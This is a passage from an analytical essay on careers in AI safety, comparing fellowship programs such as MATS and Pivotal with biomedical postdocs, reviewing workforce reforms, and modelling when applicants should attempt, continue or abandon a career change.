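Comparing how many people find jobs after their first and second fellowships can make the second look less effective than it is, because the strongest candidates tend to leave first. If 50 fellows have a 60 percent chance of a job after one fellowship and another 50 have a 10 percent chance, 35 get jobs, and only 20 of the 65 who remain are strong candidates. Even if a second fellowship raised everyone's chances by five points, only about 30 percent of those 65 would then get a job, compared with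 35 percent of the original 100 after the first.

### Extensions of 6 to 12 months

MATS's main program lasts 12 weeks, but about 75 percent of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026), so most stay 9 to 15 months in all. To get an extension, fellows must have their mentor's endorsement and pass a review of their work so far.

In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for extensions, and one criterion was having secured independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). MATS now funds extensions itself, so fellows don't have to apply for money elsewhere and can plan up to a year ahead. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months after its nine-week program and accepted about 90 percent of applicants in a recent round. When nearly everyone who applies gets an extension, receiving one is weak evidence about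 a fellow's chances of a permanent job.

Kelly-Bene cites a follow-up of 18 people from one MATS group, five months after their extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, three worked at established organizations, and three were unemployed. This looks more like waiting for permanent work than moving smoothly into it. But 18 people are too few to generalize from, and the figures include no comparison with fellows who left after the main program.

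Some evidence suggests that fellows learn useful things. The unsigned analysis of MATS data includes a 2025 survey that 123 alumni chose to answer. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills can keep growing with more time, but a second program probably adds less to a résumé than the first.

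### What retention figures leave out

MATS's claim that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security matches Clay's estimate for all nine programs. But Clay's figure is rough, because he produced it quickly with the help of AI tools and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He also estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellows worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

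Other programs report similar or higher figures with less detail. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in the field, and Talos said 70 percent in an appeal for donations.

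Low response rates leave the share of alumni working in the field uncertain. If 46 percent of alumni answer a survey, as in one by MATS, and 80 percent of those work in the field, the share among all alumni could be between 37 and 91 percent. A high share also does not show that the program caused alumni to enter the field. In the MATS survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suggests that these motivated people might have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster, and that the best applicants would presumably have taken a better offer if they had one.

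Retention figures don't distinguish someone with a lasting job from someone on a third grant. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* points out that someone counted as a successful placement may burn out or leave six months later. A better measure would be the share of alumni who have an open-ended job two years after their first fellowship, with those on fellowships and grants counted separately.

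### Comparison with the postdoc

| | Postdoc | Full-time fellowship and extension | Independent grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One to three years per appointment | About 2 to 3 months, then up to a year more | Often a few months |
| Pay | Median of about $62,200 a year at large US research universities | $6,400 a month at MATS | Varies with the grant |
| Supervision | Usually a PI | A mentor, often with a research manager | None unless the researcher arranges it |
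| Benefits | Vary by university and source of funding | Housing and meals during MATS's main program | No employer to provide them |
| Usual next step | Another postdoc, a faculty post or a job elsewhere | An extension, another application, a PhD or a job | Another application, a PhD or a job |

A fellow who takes a full-year extension at MATS and then finds no job has spent about 15 months in the program, while the whole postdoc stage in biomedicine lasts 4.5 years on average. But people on short grants have to compete more often. Someone who spent 4.5 years on six-month grants would have to win nine of them, while a postdoc might need only two or three appointments. Kelly-Bene therefore thinks the comparison may understate how insecure AI safety careers are.

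He also suspects that this insecurity causes some of the distress that people in the field attribute to thinking about catastrophe. In a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 59 percent reported burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Kelly-Bene notes that 51 percent of postdocs in another survey had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The two surveys used different questions, and neither result separates the effects of insecurity from those of long hours or poor management.

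The comparison is weakest on who benefits when a researcher stays. Unlike a PI, a donor who supports an independent researcher gets no labor from them, and has little reason to continue unless the research is good or the researcher is close to getting a job. Still, a program that advertises its retention rate has some reason to prefer that alumni stay in the field on temporary funding rather than leave.

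Independent researchers may also find it harder than postdocs or fellows to know when to stop. A PI or mentor regularly sees a postdoc's or fellow's work and can tell them if it isn't good enough, while someone working alone may learn this only when a funder turns them down, perhaps without explanation. Staying too long could also lower their later pay, as a postdoc does for many scientists who move to industry.

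## Reforms of the research workforce and what they achieved

Committees have spent decades looking for ways to get scientists out of temporary jobs sooner, but their record in US biomedicine is poor. Daniels's *A generation at risk* found that the situation had worsened about ten years after a national panel recommended new awards for young scientists, more mentoring and better data. The average age at which PhDs won their first major NIH grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2013. The share of scientists leading such grants who were 36 or younger fell from 18 percent in 1983 to 3 percent in 2010.

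A reform can improve the odds of getting a permanent post only by reducing the number of competitors or adding posts. Other reforms can reduce the harm to people who miss out, for example by paying them more or preparing them for different work. Some reforms only change who gets the posts.

### Admissions and pay

Funders can change the number of PhDs by paying for more or fewer students. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite an estimate that 10 percent more public support for graduate training produces 8 to 9 percent more doctorates. The recent cuts in US admissions suggest that less support also produces fewer doctorates, but research jobs were lost at the same time, so the cuts are a poor guide to how a planned reduction would affect graduates.

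Raising pay is a less direct way to reduce the number of trainees. An NIH advisory group recommended it in 2012, partly so that labs would want fewer trainees. In 2018 reformers proposed a $1,000 tax on PIs who hire postdocs. They also proposed that pay rise steeply with experience, so that keeping a postdoc for years would become expensive. The steeper scale was never adopted. On the NIH's fellowship scale, a fifth-year postdoc earned 14 percent more than a first-year in 2017 and 13 percent more in 2024.

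The next group of advisers wanted a minimum salary of $70,000. The NIH instead raised its starting stipend from $56,484 in fiscal 2023 to $62,652 in 2025. It expected to fund slightly fewer fellowships as a result, according to Times Higher Education's *NIH raises postdoctoral salaries below target*. Yet the total number of US postdocs rose by 6.1 percent in 2024, the year of the biggest raise, NCSES reports. This is only weak evidence that pay doesn't affect the number of postdocs, because most postdocs are paid from grants rather than NIH fellowships, inflation offset part of the raise, and the number of postdocs was still recovering from the pandemic.

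Even the full raise to $70,000 would have done little to improve a postdoc's odds of getting a tenure-track job. A fixed budget pays for about 10 percent fewer postdocs at $70,000 than at $62,652. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a finding that 17 percent of scientists who take a postdoc eventually get a tenure-track job. With a tenth fewer postdocs and the same number of jobs, that share would rise to 19 percent. The main benefit of higher pay is that the other 81 percent would lose less by doing a postdoc.

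The best evidence that labs respond to the price of labor comes from undergraduate research assistants. Education Research Report's *Exposure to Science and Scientific Careers* (2025) summarizes a study of thousands of university labs before and after states raised their minimum wage. The increases reduced the number of undergraduate research assistants by 7.4 percent, and affected students graduated with 18.1 percent fewer quarters of lab experience. The labs saved money by turning away students who had not yet had a chance to learn whether they liked research.

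Labs can also switch to cheaper trainees. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of postdocs on NIH grants fell by about 1,100 from 30,000 and the number of staff scientists fell by 353, while the number of graduate students rose by 5,300. These changes came before the large raise, so pay was probably not the main cause. But raising pay only for postdocs gives PIs another reason to take on graduate students instead.

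### Limits on temporary jobs

A limit on years as a postdoc forces people to move on before they have lost too much time. But it creates no permanent posts, and it can increase the number of people who miss out on one. Suppose labs employ 600 postdocs at a time, and 20 faculty posts open each year. If postdocs stay for six years, labs hire 100 a year and one in five gets a post. If a new rule limits postdocs to four years and labs still want 600, labs must hire 150 a year, and the chance of a post falls to 13 percent. The number of people who miss out rises from 80 to 130 a year, although each of them spends four years as a postdoc instead of six.

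The NIH has applied a milder limit to its K99/R00 award, which supports postdocs as they become professors. Since fiscal 2014, applicants can have no more than four years of postdoctoral experience, down from five. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists seemed to win their first major grant about a year sooner after the change. But the rule also excluded able people. Of 323 cancer researchers who had won a major grant without ever applying for the award, 31 percent said they had been ineligible, some because of the time limit and others because they had trained as physicians. Schmidt and colleagues suggested allowing six years. Everyone surveyed had won a major grant anyway, so the survey could not show how many careers the limit had ended.

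German law generally lets universities employ researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and six years after it (nine in medicine), with separate rules for externally funded jobs. In 2016 parliament amended the law to discourage very short contracts. The official evaluation, *Evaluation des novellierten Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetzes* (Sommer, Jongmanns and colleagues, 2022), put the average contract at about 22 months, longer than before, because universities were offering more three-year contracts. GEW (2022), an education union, took a lower average of 18 months from the same evaluation, perhaps because it counted only some of the contracts.

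Longer contracts did not lead to permanent jobs. According to GEW's summary of the evaluation, 84 percent of research staff at universities were still on fixed-term contracts. The trade union federation DGB (2026) put the share among all academic staff except professors at over 80 percent in 2024. The research ministry (BMFTR) conceded in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026) that the improvements since 2015 had not been stable or lasting enough.

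The government sent a revised bill to parliament's upper house in August 2026, too recently for it to have affected anyone's career. *Kommentar zum Referentenentwurf des BMFTR zur Reform des WissZeitVG* (2026), a response to the ministry's draft by Die Junge Akademie, an academy of younger scholars, warned that the reform might only prolong insecurity unless universities had to plan for permanent posts. University leaders pointed out in a statement (HRK, 2026) that the law governs fixed-term contracts, not university staffing as a whole. Both points help explain the disappointing results so far, because ending a fixed-term contract doesn't give a university the money for a permanent salary.

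### Permanent posts

Germany has had more success when it paid for posts directly. A program that began in 2016 offered universities money for up to 1,000 additional tenure-track professorships, and they filled 971 of them, according to the science news service idw. Universities might have created some of these posts without the money. The program also helps the first researchers appointed much more than those who come after them, because a professor appointed at 35 may hold the post for 30 years.

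Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a simulation in which ending mandatory retirement for US professors reduced the number of younger scientists hired into tenure-track posts by roughly 20 percent.

Many reformers would rather create permanent jobs for scientists who don't run their own labs. In 2016 the National Cancer Institute launched the R50 award, which pays such scientists' salaries for up to five years, and by 2018 more than 50 people held one. The institute's *NCI Research Specialist Award (R50)* quotes satisfied holders, including one who now worries less about job security and writing grants. It gives no figures on whether holders stay in research longer than similar scientists without the award, and no outcome evaluation seems to be available. The award makes a job more secure but not permanent, because it lasts only as long as its funding.

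Cost is the main obstacle to replacing trainees with staff scientists. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* proposed that the NIH pay labs the difference. By Stephan's estimate of relative pay, the money that pays for 100 postdocs would pay for only 50 to 67 staff scientists. There would also be far fewer openings for new PhDs. If postdocs stay for four years and staff scientists for 20, the 100 postdoc jobs would have 25 openings a year and the staff scientist jobs about three. Fewer people would spend years in a postdoc that doesn't lead to an academic research job, but many more would have to leave academic research as soon as they finished their PhDs.

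### Grants for new scientists

Grants for young scientists often help the winners without adding posts. Daniels concluded that people were getting their first major grant later mainly because they were becoming professors later. When scientists aged 45 or under applied, their success rate was at most three percentage points lower than older applicants'. Without that gap, they would have won almost 1,000 more grants over ten years, or about 100 a year, which is very few for a funder that supports tens of thousands.

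In May 2017 the NIH planned to limit each investigator to the equivalent of about three standard grants, which it expected to free up enough money for about 1,600 new awards. A month later, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, it dropped the plan without trying it and instead promised to support up to 2,000 additional investigators over five years.

The K99/R00 award has a better record. It pays for up to two years as a postdoc, then up to three years of independent research if the holder finds a faculty post. Schmidt and colleagues followed applicants to the National Cancer Institute between 2007 and 2017. Of the winners, 65.6 percent later won a standard NIH grant or its equivalent, compared with 32.4 percent of unfunded applicants whose proposals reviewers had discussed. The award did not achieve its aim of speeding people up, as both groups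 took about ten years from the PhD to that grant.

The gap of 33 percentage points probably overstates the award's effect. Reviewers typically discuss the better half of applications, but the institute funded only about a fifth, so many of the unsuccessful applicants in this comparison were probably weaker candidates. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a more careful study of the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, which are smaller awards. It matched fellows with similar scientists and found that the fellows were about 5 percentage points more likely to win a standard grant later.

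Even if the K99/R00 award caused the whole gap, a university that hires a winner may be hiring them instead of someone else. The award's three years of research money might persuade some departments to open an additional post, but the evaluation did not count posts. Some winners never become professors. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* found 329 people who had won the award by 2019 but never moved on to its faculty phase, and could not determine what happened to them.

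Longer grants look more promising than grants that are easier to win. *From improvised to intentional*, an article about the careers of physician-scientists, reports that lowering the standard for new investigators helped more applicants win a first grant but did not help them win a second. When the National Cancer Institute gave some new investigators seven years of funding instead of the usual five, the share who won a second grant rose by nearly 40 percent, to about 35 percent within four years. However, the institute may have given the longer grants to stronger scientists, which would explain some of the increase.

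### Career information and training

Universities can publish what their PhD graduates go on to do. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, a link to placement records did not deter students from postdocs, but the experiment did not test how universities would react to publishing such records. A department that has to show applicants a poor record might admit fewer students or do more to help its graduates find work.

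Other reforms try to prepare PhD students for jobs outside academia, where most of them will end up. In 2014 and 2015 the NIH awarded 17 universities nonrenewable five-year grants for a program called BEST. It offered students workshops, visits to employers and, at some universities, internships. Many professors feared that the program would distract students from research.

Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues (2021) tested that fear in *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development*, using records of 1,742 students at ten of the universities. Participants finished their PhDs 1.6 months sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and published about as many papers as other students. The data make an average delay of more than half a month unlikely. Students chose whether to take part, so participants may have been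 better organized than other students, which could hide some of any delay or drop in publications. The study did not examine whether participants got better jobs or got them sooner, which was the point of the program.

### Which reforms suit AI safety

| Reform | Who could do it in AI safety | Does AI safety have the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Train fewer people | Donors and fellowship programs | Possibly, if training places are growing faster than jobs |
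| Pay trainees more | Donors and fellowship programs | Mainly in unpaid programs, since mentors rarely depend on cheap fellows |
| Limit time in temporary jobs | Donors | Unclear, because nobody counts people who live on successive grants |
| Make grants longer | Donors | Yes, for independent researchers and small nonprofits |
| Fund trainees' first jobs | Donors | Yes where employers lack money, but not where they lack supervisors |
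| Create permanent support jobs | Employers | Yes, since research managers are scarce |
| Prepare people for other roles | Fellowship programs | Yes, since employers lack security and operations staff |

Reform should be easier in AI safety than in US science, where thousands of PIs decide separately how many trainees to hire. In AI safety, a few donors pay for many of the fellowships and many of the nonprofit jobs that fellows hope to get. A donor can compare its spending on each and move money between them within a year.

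A donor could copy the K99/R00 award by promising the best fellows a year's salary that they can take to any organization that hires them. This would help small nonprofits and universities, but not an employer such as METR that lacks talent rather than money. Like the original award, it might only lead employers to hire the funded candidate instead of someone else.

Some proposals for AI safety fellowships also closely resemble BEST. The people MATS interviewed suggested placing governance fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, because fellows learn little about how policy works from writing papers alone. They also wanted technical fellows to practice on large shared codebases like those at AI companies. BEST's results suggest that such experience need not slow research, but a three-month fellow has far less time than a PhD student to catch up.

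### Mentor evaluations, shared applications and published outcomes

Some employers asked MATS to replace the usual glowing references with a structured evaluation of each fellow. The mentor would rate the fellow's speed, communication, independence and research taste (judgment about what is worth studying). But MATS mentors' ratings of separate qualities have mostly reflected a single general impression, so asking for more ratings may add little.

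A ranking would be harder to inflate. A mentor could report, for example, that someone was the third best of 12 fellows they had supervised, and employers could check later whether the higher-ranked fellows did better work. Independence would still be hard to judge. The interviewees said three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

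Shared applications could spare candidates from repeating similar tests for each employer. MATS already has a hiring database of its alumni, which Ryan Kidd mentions in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. A wider pool could include people who nearly got into MATS, such as the 63 on the waitlist for summer 2026, if they agreed. As with Italy's national qualification for professors, candidates would need to qualify only once, but more of them might qualify than there are jobs.

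Sharing verdicts on candidates would be riskier than sharing the evidence behind them. Suppose a good candidate has a 20 percent chance of impressing any one program. If five programs judge independently, the candidate has a 67 percent chance of at least one offer. If all five rely on the same score, the chance stays at 20 percent, and one unlucky assessment shuts the candidate out everywhere. Programs could share coding tests, writing samples and references but make their own decisions.

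Fellowship programs could also publish more detailed data on outcomes. Kidd has suggested tracking participants in several programs over time to compare the programs. He estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies, and that 22 percent work on safety at for-profit companies. Donors and applicants can learn more from such a breakdown than from a single retention rate. But programs might compete on these figures by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway. Also tracking applicants who were narrowly rejected would reveal this.

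### Research managers and new organizations

MATS found growing demand for people who support research, run projects that involve several organizations and turn technical results into policy. These jobs resemble those of staff scientists, but a staff scientist in a biology lab does work that trainees would otherwise do, while a research manager in AI safety could let a senior researcher take on more trainees. In the earlier model of the supervisor shortage, the field grows by 25 percent a year when each senior supervises one junior. If managers allowed every two seniors to supervise three juniors, growth would rise to 37.5 percent. Whether managers could do this depends on how much of supervision is planning and feedback that they can take over, and how much requires the senior's own scientific judgment.

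Kidd mainly proposes starting more organizations. He argues that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new ones, and he wants donors to ask explicitly for proposals to found them. An experienced MATS mentor replied that founding an AI safety organization is very hard, and struggled to think of a successful one without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If so, new organizations will at first compete with existing ones for highly experienced people, who are the scarcest.

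Oliver Habryka feared that young founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which he thought would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two companies like that, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka expected many more such companies within a year or two because the business had only recently become profitable.

Habryka also noted that anyone who only wants the field to grow can join a large existing employer, which can absorb plenty of people. But head-count limits stop some large organizations from hiring juniors whom their staff have time to supervise. A new organization would add the most jobs if its founders came from one of these employers, since they could then supervise people they had not been allowed to hire.

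## When to try, when to continue and when to leave

Better programs and more jobs would help later applicants, but someone considering a move into AI safety today has to decide under the present system. An attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail. But even a successful attempt may not benefit the field, because the applicant may get a job that someone equally good would otherwise have done.

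### The odds that justify a career change

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025), Dan MacKinlay models both questions. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Such a job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations, but she values the work itself at $100,000, so her net gain would be $22,000.

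The model discounts future gains steeply, as someone might who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. At a discount rate of one-third a year, a gain of $22,000 a year is worth about $66,000 in total. Each year out of work costs Alice $50,000. If 24 suitable jobs open in a year, each application costs her about $2,080. Her break-even chance of success per application is

(cost of a year out of work ÷ openings per year) ÷ total value of the job

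or 2,080 ÷ 66,000, which is 3.2 percent. With those odds and 12 applications in six months, she has about a 32 percent chance of getting a job. The gamble breaks even although it fails two times out of three.

The result depends heavily on how much good Alice thinks she would do, so two sensible people with the same odds and savings can reach opposite decisions. If she values the work at $80,000 instead of $100,000, her yearly gain falls to $2,000 and her break-even chance rises to 35 percent per application. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that one more safety researcher does as much good as $5 million a year in donations to effective charities. If Alice believed that, a chance of one in 7,000 would be enough.

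### How many applicants the field can use

When an attempt fails, the field loses the good that the applicant would otherwise have done, which in Alice's case is about $9,000 in donations over six months. The benefit of one more applicant is the chance that she is better than someone the field would otherwise have hired.

Suppose there are 100 jobs and employers always hire the best applicants. A newcomer who gets a job displaces the weakest of the 100 current employees, so she adds only the difference between her contribution and that person's. The likely size of that difference depends on the shape of the talent distribution.

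In an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance that someone's ability exceeds t is e^(−t/μ). Among people above a cutoff t, the share who exceed it by at least a further y is

e^(−(t + y)/μ) ÷ e^(−t/μ) = e^(−y/μ)

The result doesn't depend on the cutoff t, so people above any cutoff exceed it by μ on average. A larger applicant pool raises the standard for getting a job, but a successful applicant still adds only as much as the average applicant would produce.

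A heavy-tailed distribution has more extreme talents. In the Pareto distribution, a simple example, the chance of exceeding t is (m/t)^α, where m is the lowest possible ability and a smaller α means a heavier tail. People above a cutoff t exceed it by an average of

t ÷ (α − 1)

If α is 2, their average lead equals the cutoff. Quadrupling the number of applicants doubles the cutoff, so the amount a successful applicant adds doubles too. MacKinlay uses a different heavy-tailed distribution, the Fréchet, but its upper tail behaves the same way.

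The table compares the two cases, with α at 2. It measures ability in multiples of the average applicant's yearly output.

| Applicants for 100 jobs | Chance of a job | Added by a successful applicant, exponential | Expected gain from one more applicant, exponential | Added by a successful applicant, heavy tail | Expected gain from one more applicant, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
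| 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 16 | 0.016 |

The field does best when the expected gain from one more applicant equals the loss from one more failed attempt. If that loss is 0.02 in the same units, the best number of applicants is 5,000 in the exponential case and 62,500 with the heavy tail. Beyond that number the field has over-entry, meaning the loss from one more entrant exceeds the expected gain.

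### Does the model show over-entry?

MacKinlay assumes that people keep entering until an attempt no longer looks worthwhile to them, even after they allow for the person they might displace. In his revised model with a heavy tail, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants but ends up with about 178,000. In a heavy-tailed case in the first draft, the corresponding figures were about 30,000 and more than 400,000. With lighter tails, the draft model produced too few applicants, because what a successful applicant adds does not make up for the pay and donations the applicant gives up.

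The enormous surplus seems to come from how the model calculates an applicant's chances. It sets each application's chance of success to the number of jobs divided by the number of applicants, but that ratio is an applicant's overall chance of getting a job that year. Someone who applies for a dozen jobs therefore appears to have about a dozen times her real chance, which makes trying look much too attractive.

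If the ratio instead applies to a whole six-month attempt, the same figures give an equilibrium of about 1,000 applicants, far below the optimum. A failed attempt costs Alice $25,000 but costs the field only about $9,000, so her potential loss deters her more than the field's loss would justify. Over-entry is more likely among people who overestimate their chances, or who can apply cheaply but take up a lot of other people's time.

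Several other assumptions are weak:

- Employers in the model identify the best candidates perfectly. Real selection is noisy, so the field may reject an exceptional newcomer, and it gains less from a larger pool.
- Reviewing applications costs nothing, on the grounds that overwhelmed employers stop reading. But an applicant whose form nobody reads can't improve the quality of the people hired.
- Applicants know nothing about their own ability. If strong people know that they are strong, a crowd will put them off less than it puts off others.
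- The number of jobs is fixed. Someone who founds an organization or becomes a supervisor creates jobs for others.

Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of the output distribution is. If output were exponentially distributed, the best 1 percent of people would account for 5.6 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent under the heavy tail in the table. Employers could look for signs of a heavy tail by checking whether hiring rounds with many more applicants produced noticeably better hires, as MacKinlay suggests.

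His advice doesn't depend on the size of the surplus. He thinks people like Alice should usually keep their jobs and donate, unless they have specific evidence that they are exceptional. They can look for that evidence by applying for a few jobs before they resign. Each application then takes some evenings instead of costing $2,080 in lost income and savings. The advice applies much less to students and recent graduates, who have less to give up.

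Recruiters can also reduce failed attempts by choosing people before they give anything up. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes a workshop whose organizers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. After two days of talks and discussions, the organizers helped interested participants with applications. The proposal would add grants for people who decide to change careers. This approach should waste less of people's time than an open call, though it will miss talented people who haven't yet won a prize.

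### Learning from rejections

In MacKinlay's model, Alice has the same chance with every application, so if the first is worth making, the hundredth is too. Real applicants, however, learn from their results. In 1979, the economist Boyan Jovanovic built a theory of job changes on this kind of learning. In his theory, a worker's productivity in a particular job is unknown at the start and gradually becomes clear with time in the job. Workers stay if they turn out to be a good match and leave if they don't.

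The option to leave can again make a long shot worth trying, but its value depends on how many working years remain. Suppose a job is worth 100 a year to someone who fits it and nothing to someone who doesn't, while the best alternative is worth 50. A newcomer has a 30 percent chance of fitting and will find out after a year. The first year is worth 30 on average, 20 less than the alternative. If the newcomer has ten working years left, a good fit brings an extra 50 a year for the last nine. Given the 30 percent chance of fitting, that gain is worth 135 on average, far more than the 20 lost in the first year.

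With only two years left, the average gain is 15 and the trial isn't worth making. Uncertainty that justifies a trial early in a career may not justify one later.

In Jovanovic's theory, how well someone performs depends on the match between the worker and the job. Someone who does badly at interpretability research may do well at security or at managing a research team, so a bad match is a reason to leave the job but not necessarily the field. Rejected applicants, though, have usually had no chance to try the work, so they have to judge their fit from other people's decisions, which are noisy.

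Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much a rejection should matter. Take a fellowship that accepts 5.7 percent of applicants, as MATS did in summer 2026, and call applicants strong if they belong in the true top 5.7 percent. In the earlier selection model, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and quality, a strong applicant has about a 26 percent chance of getting in. Everyone else has about 4.5 percent. A strong applicant therefore gets rejected 74 percent of the time and other applicants 95.5 percent, so each rejection multiplies the odds of being strong by

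0.74 ÷ 0.955 = 0.775

Someone who starts out thinking they have an even chance of being strong should revise that estimate as follows. The third column assumes much more accurate selection, with a correlation of 0.9.

| Independent rejections in a row | Chance of being strong, noisy selection | Chance of being strong, accurate selection | Share of strong applicants with this record, noisy selection |
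|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| 6 | 18% | 0.2% | 16% |

One rejection from a program with a noisy selection process should hardly change anyone's mind. Six rejections should, but the applicant in this example still has about an 8 percent chance with the next program, better than the average applicant's.

The starting estimate matters a great deal. An applicant with no reason to expect success should start at 5.7 percent, not 50, and would be down to 1.3 percent after six rejections. Published work can justify a higher starting estimate, as can praise from a researcher who has seen the applicant's work and has no reason to flatter. Enthusiasm for the subject is a poor reason to start higher, since most applicants have it.

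The calculation also treats the six decisions as independent. If all six programs relied on the same test score, the applicant would have learned no more from six rejections than from one, and the estimate should be 44 percent instead of 18. Real programs probably fall between these two cases. Six rejections are much stronger evidence if the programs looked at different things, such as a coding test, a research proposal and an interview, than if they all relied on the same résumé.

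How far an applicant gets also matters. Anyone on MATS's waitlist for summer 2026 had reached the top 9 percent of applicants, which is good news for someone who had expected to be average. MacKinlay's rule that people should keep their jobs if a major funder refuses them a career-change grant is a sensible way to limit financial risk, but one refusal is weak evidence that someone lacks ability.

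### Setting a date to decide

An applicant who reconsiders after every rejection can make the mistake of quitting in disappointment after the first few, or of carrying on indefinitely because another deadline is always a few weeks away and one more application is a small effort compared with a career. A year of such decisions would cost Alice $50,000.

Setting a review date in advance guards against both quitting too early and staying too long. The applicant writes down what would justify continuing, such as a job offer or a senior researcher willing to recommend them, and doesn't reconsider before that date. If they have no such evidence by then, they return to other work.

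The date should leave time for enough decisions to come in. In the noisy example, a strong applicant who plans to stop after three straight rejections has a 41 percent chance of giving up by mistake. With a limit of six, the risk falls to 16 percent, but about 24 percent of the other applicants will also get at least one acceptance by then. Because some hiring processes take many months, a review after half a year may rest on only two or three results. It may be better to set limits on both spending and rejections, and to apply from an existing job until either limit is reached.

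Leaving won't bring back money and time already spent, so they should affect the decision only through how they changed the chance of success. Suppose Alice has spent $25,000 on a first attempt and could spend the same on another six months. If she now has a 20 percent chance of a job worth $66,000, the second attempt is worth $13,200, less than it would cost, and she should stop. If the first attempt taught her enough to raise her chance to 45 percent, the second is worth $29,700 and she should continue.

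The same applies to the career she would leave. An engineer may stay in a job she dislikes because she spent ten years getting good at it. Her skills are a reason to stay if they will earn her high pay in future, but the effort she spent gaining them is not.

### Quitting on the toss of a coin

There is some experimental evidence that people wait too long to make big changes. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people struggling with a decision to let a website toss a coin for them. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. Two and six months later, Levitt asked participants what they had done and how happy they were on a scale of 1 to 10.

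People who had made an important change were about a point happier than those who had not. This is weak evidence that the change made them happier, because people who change jobs may differ in other ways from those who stay. The coin toss helps because it divided people at random. On important questions, people whose toss came up for change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make one. If they were also happier on average, the extra changes were probably the reason.

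To estimate the effect of a change, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who changed. If the people told to change had been 0.2 points happier, for example, the estimated effect of changing would have been about 1.8 points. This also magnifies chance differences about ninefold, so the results are imprecise. For important decisions, he found no clear effect after two months but a large gain after six. Quitting a job had a large and statistically significant benefit at six months. *Heads or Tails* (2021), the published version, adds that people told to change were more satisfied with their decisions.

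Levitt recruited most participants through social media linked to Freakonomics, his economics podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and educated. They were also undecided, so the results don't apply to people who are content where they are. Completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, and Levitt estimated that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behavior. He also surveyed friends and relatives of some participants and found no sign that people had exaggerated their happiness after a change.

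For AI safety, the result is a reason for an undecided engineer to leave her job and try the field, and equally a reason for someone on a third short grant to stop. But it isn't evidence of whether the change did anyone else any good. Alice might be happier in AI safety even if an equally good applicant would have taken the job, and an able researcher might be happier after leaving even though the field would be worse off without her.

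### Advice for different applicants

People in AI safety give applicants advice that seems contradictory, partly because they have different applicants in mind.

| Advice | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Apply even at 3.5 percent odds | Students and others who can apply in a few hours | People whose time would be better spent on another application |
| Tell people early that it won't work out | Mentors and managers who have watched someone work | Reviewers who have seen only an application form |
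| Stop applying and start working | Self-directed people with savings, or with a job that leaves them spare time | People who would have to neglect dependents or debts, and newcomers to lobbying |
| Send tailored rejection letters | Programs that can tell near misses from weak applicants | Programs that have barely assessed the people they reject |

The Pivotal fellowship makes the case for applying in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. It offers a calculator based on a simple formula:

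chance of success × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

One of its examples is an undergraduate with only a 2 percent chance. The fellowship would give her £7,500 in money and expenses and £8,000 in other benefits, and she would give up £3,000 from part-time work. The application takes four hours, which she values at £80, and Pivotal adds £10 for what she learns. She comes out ahead by

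0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180

By contrast, an early-career professional with a 10 percent chance of acceptance loses £20 on average if the application takes three hours, because she would give up £16,000 in pay if accepted. If it takes two hours, she gains £40 on average. Pivotal therefore advises people who are unsure to write a short, targeted application.

The argument works mainly because this application is short. The undergraduate would lose £180 on average if it took 22 hours, as one unsuccessful MATS application did. The argument doesn't depend much on displacement. Even if the £8,000 in other benefits disappeared, because someone just as good would have taken her place and she gained no useful contacts, she would still be £20 ahead.

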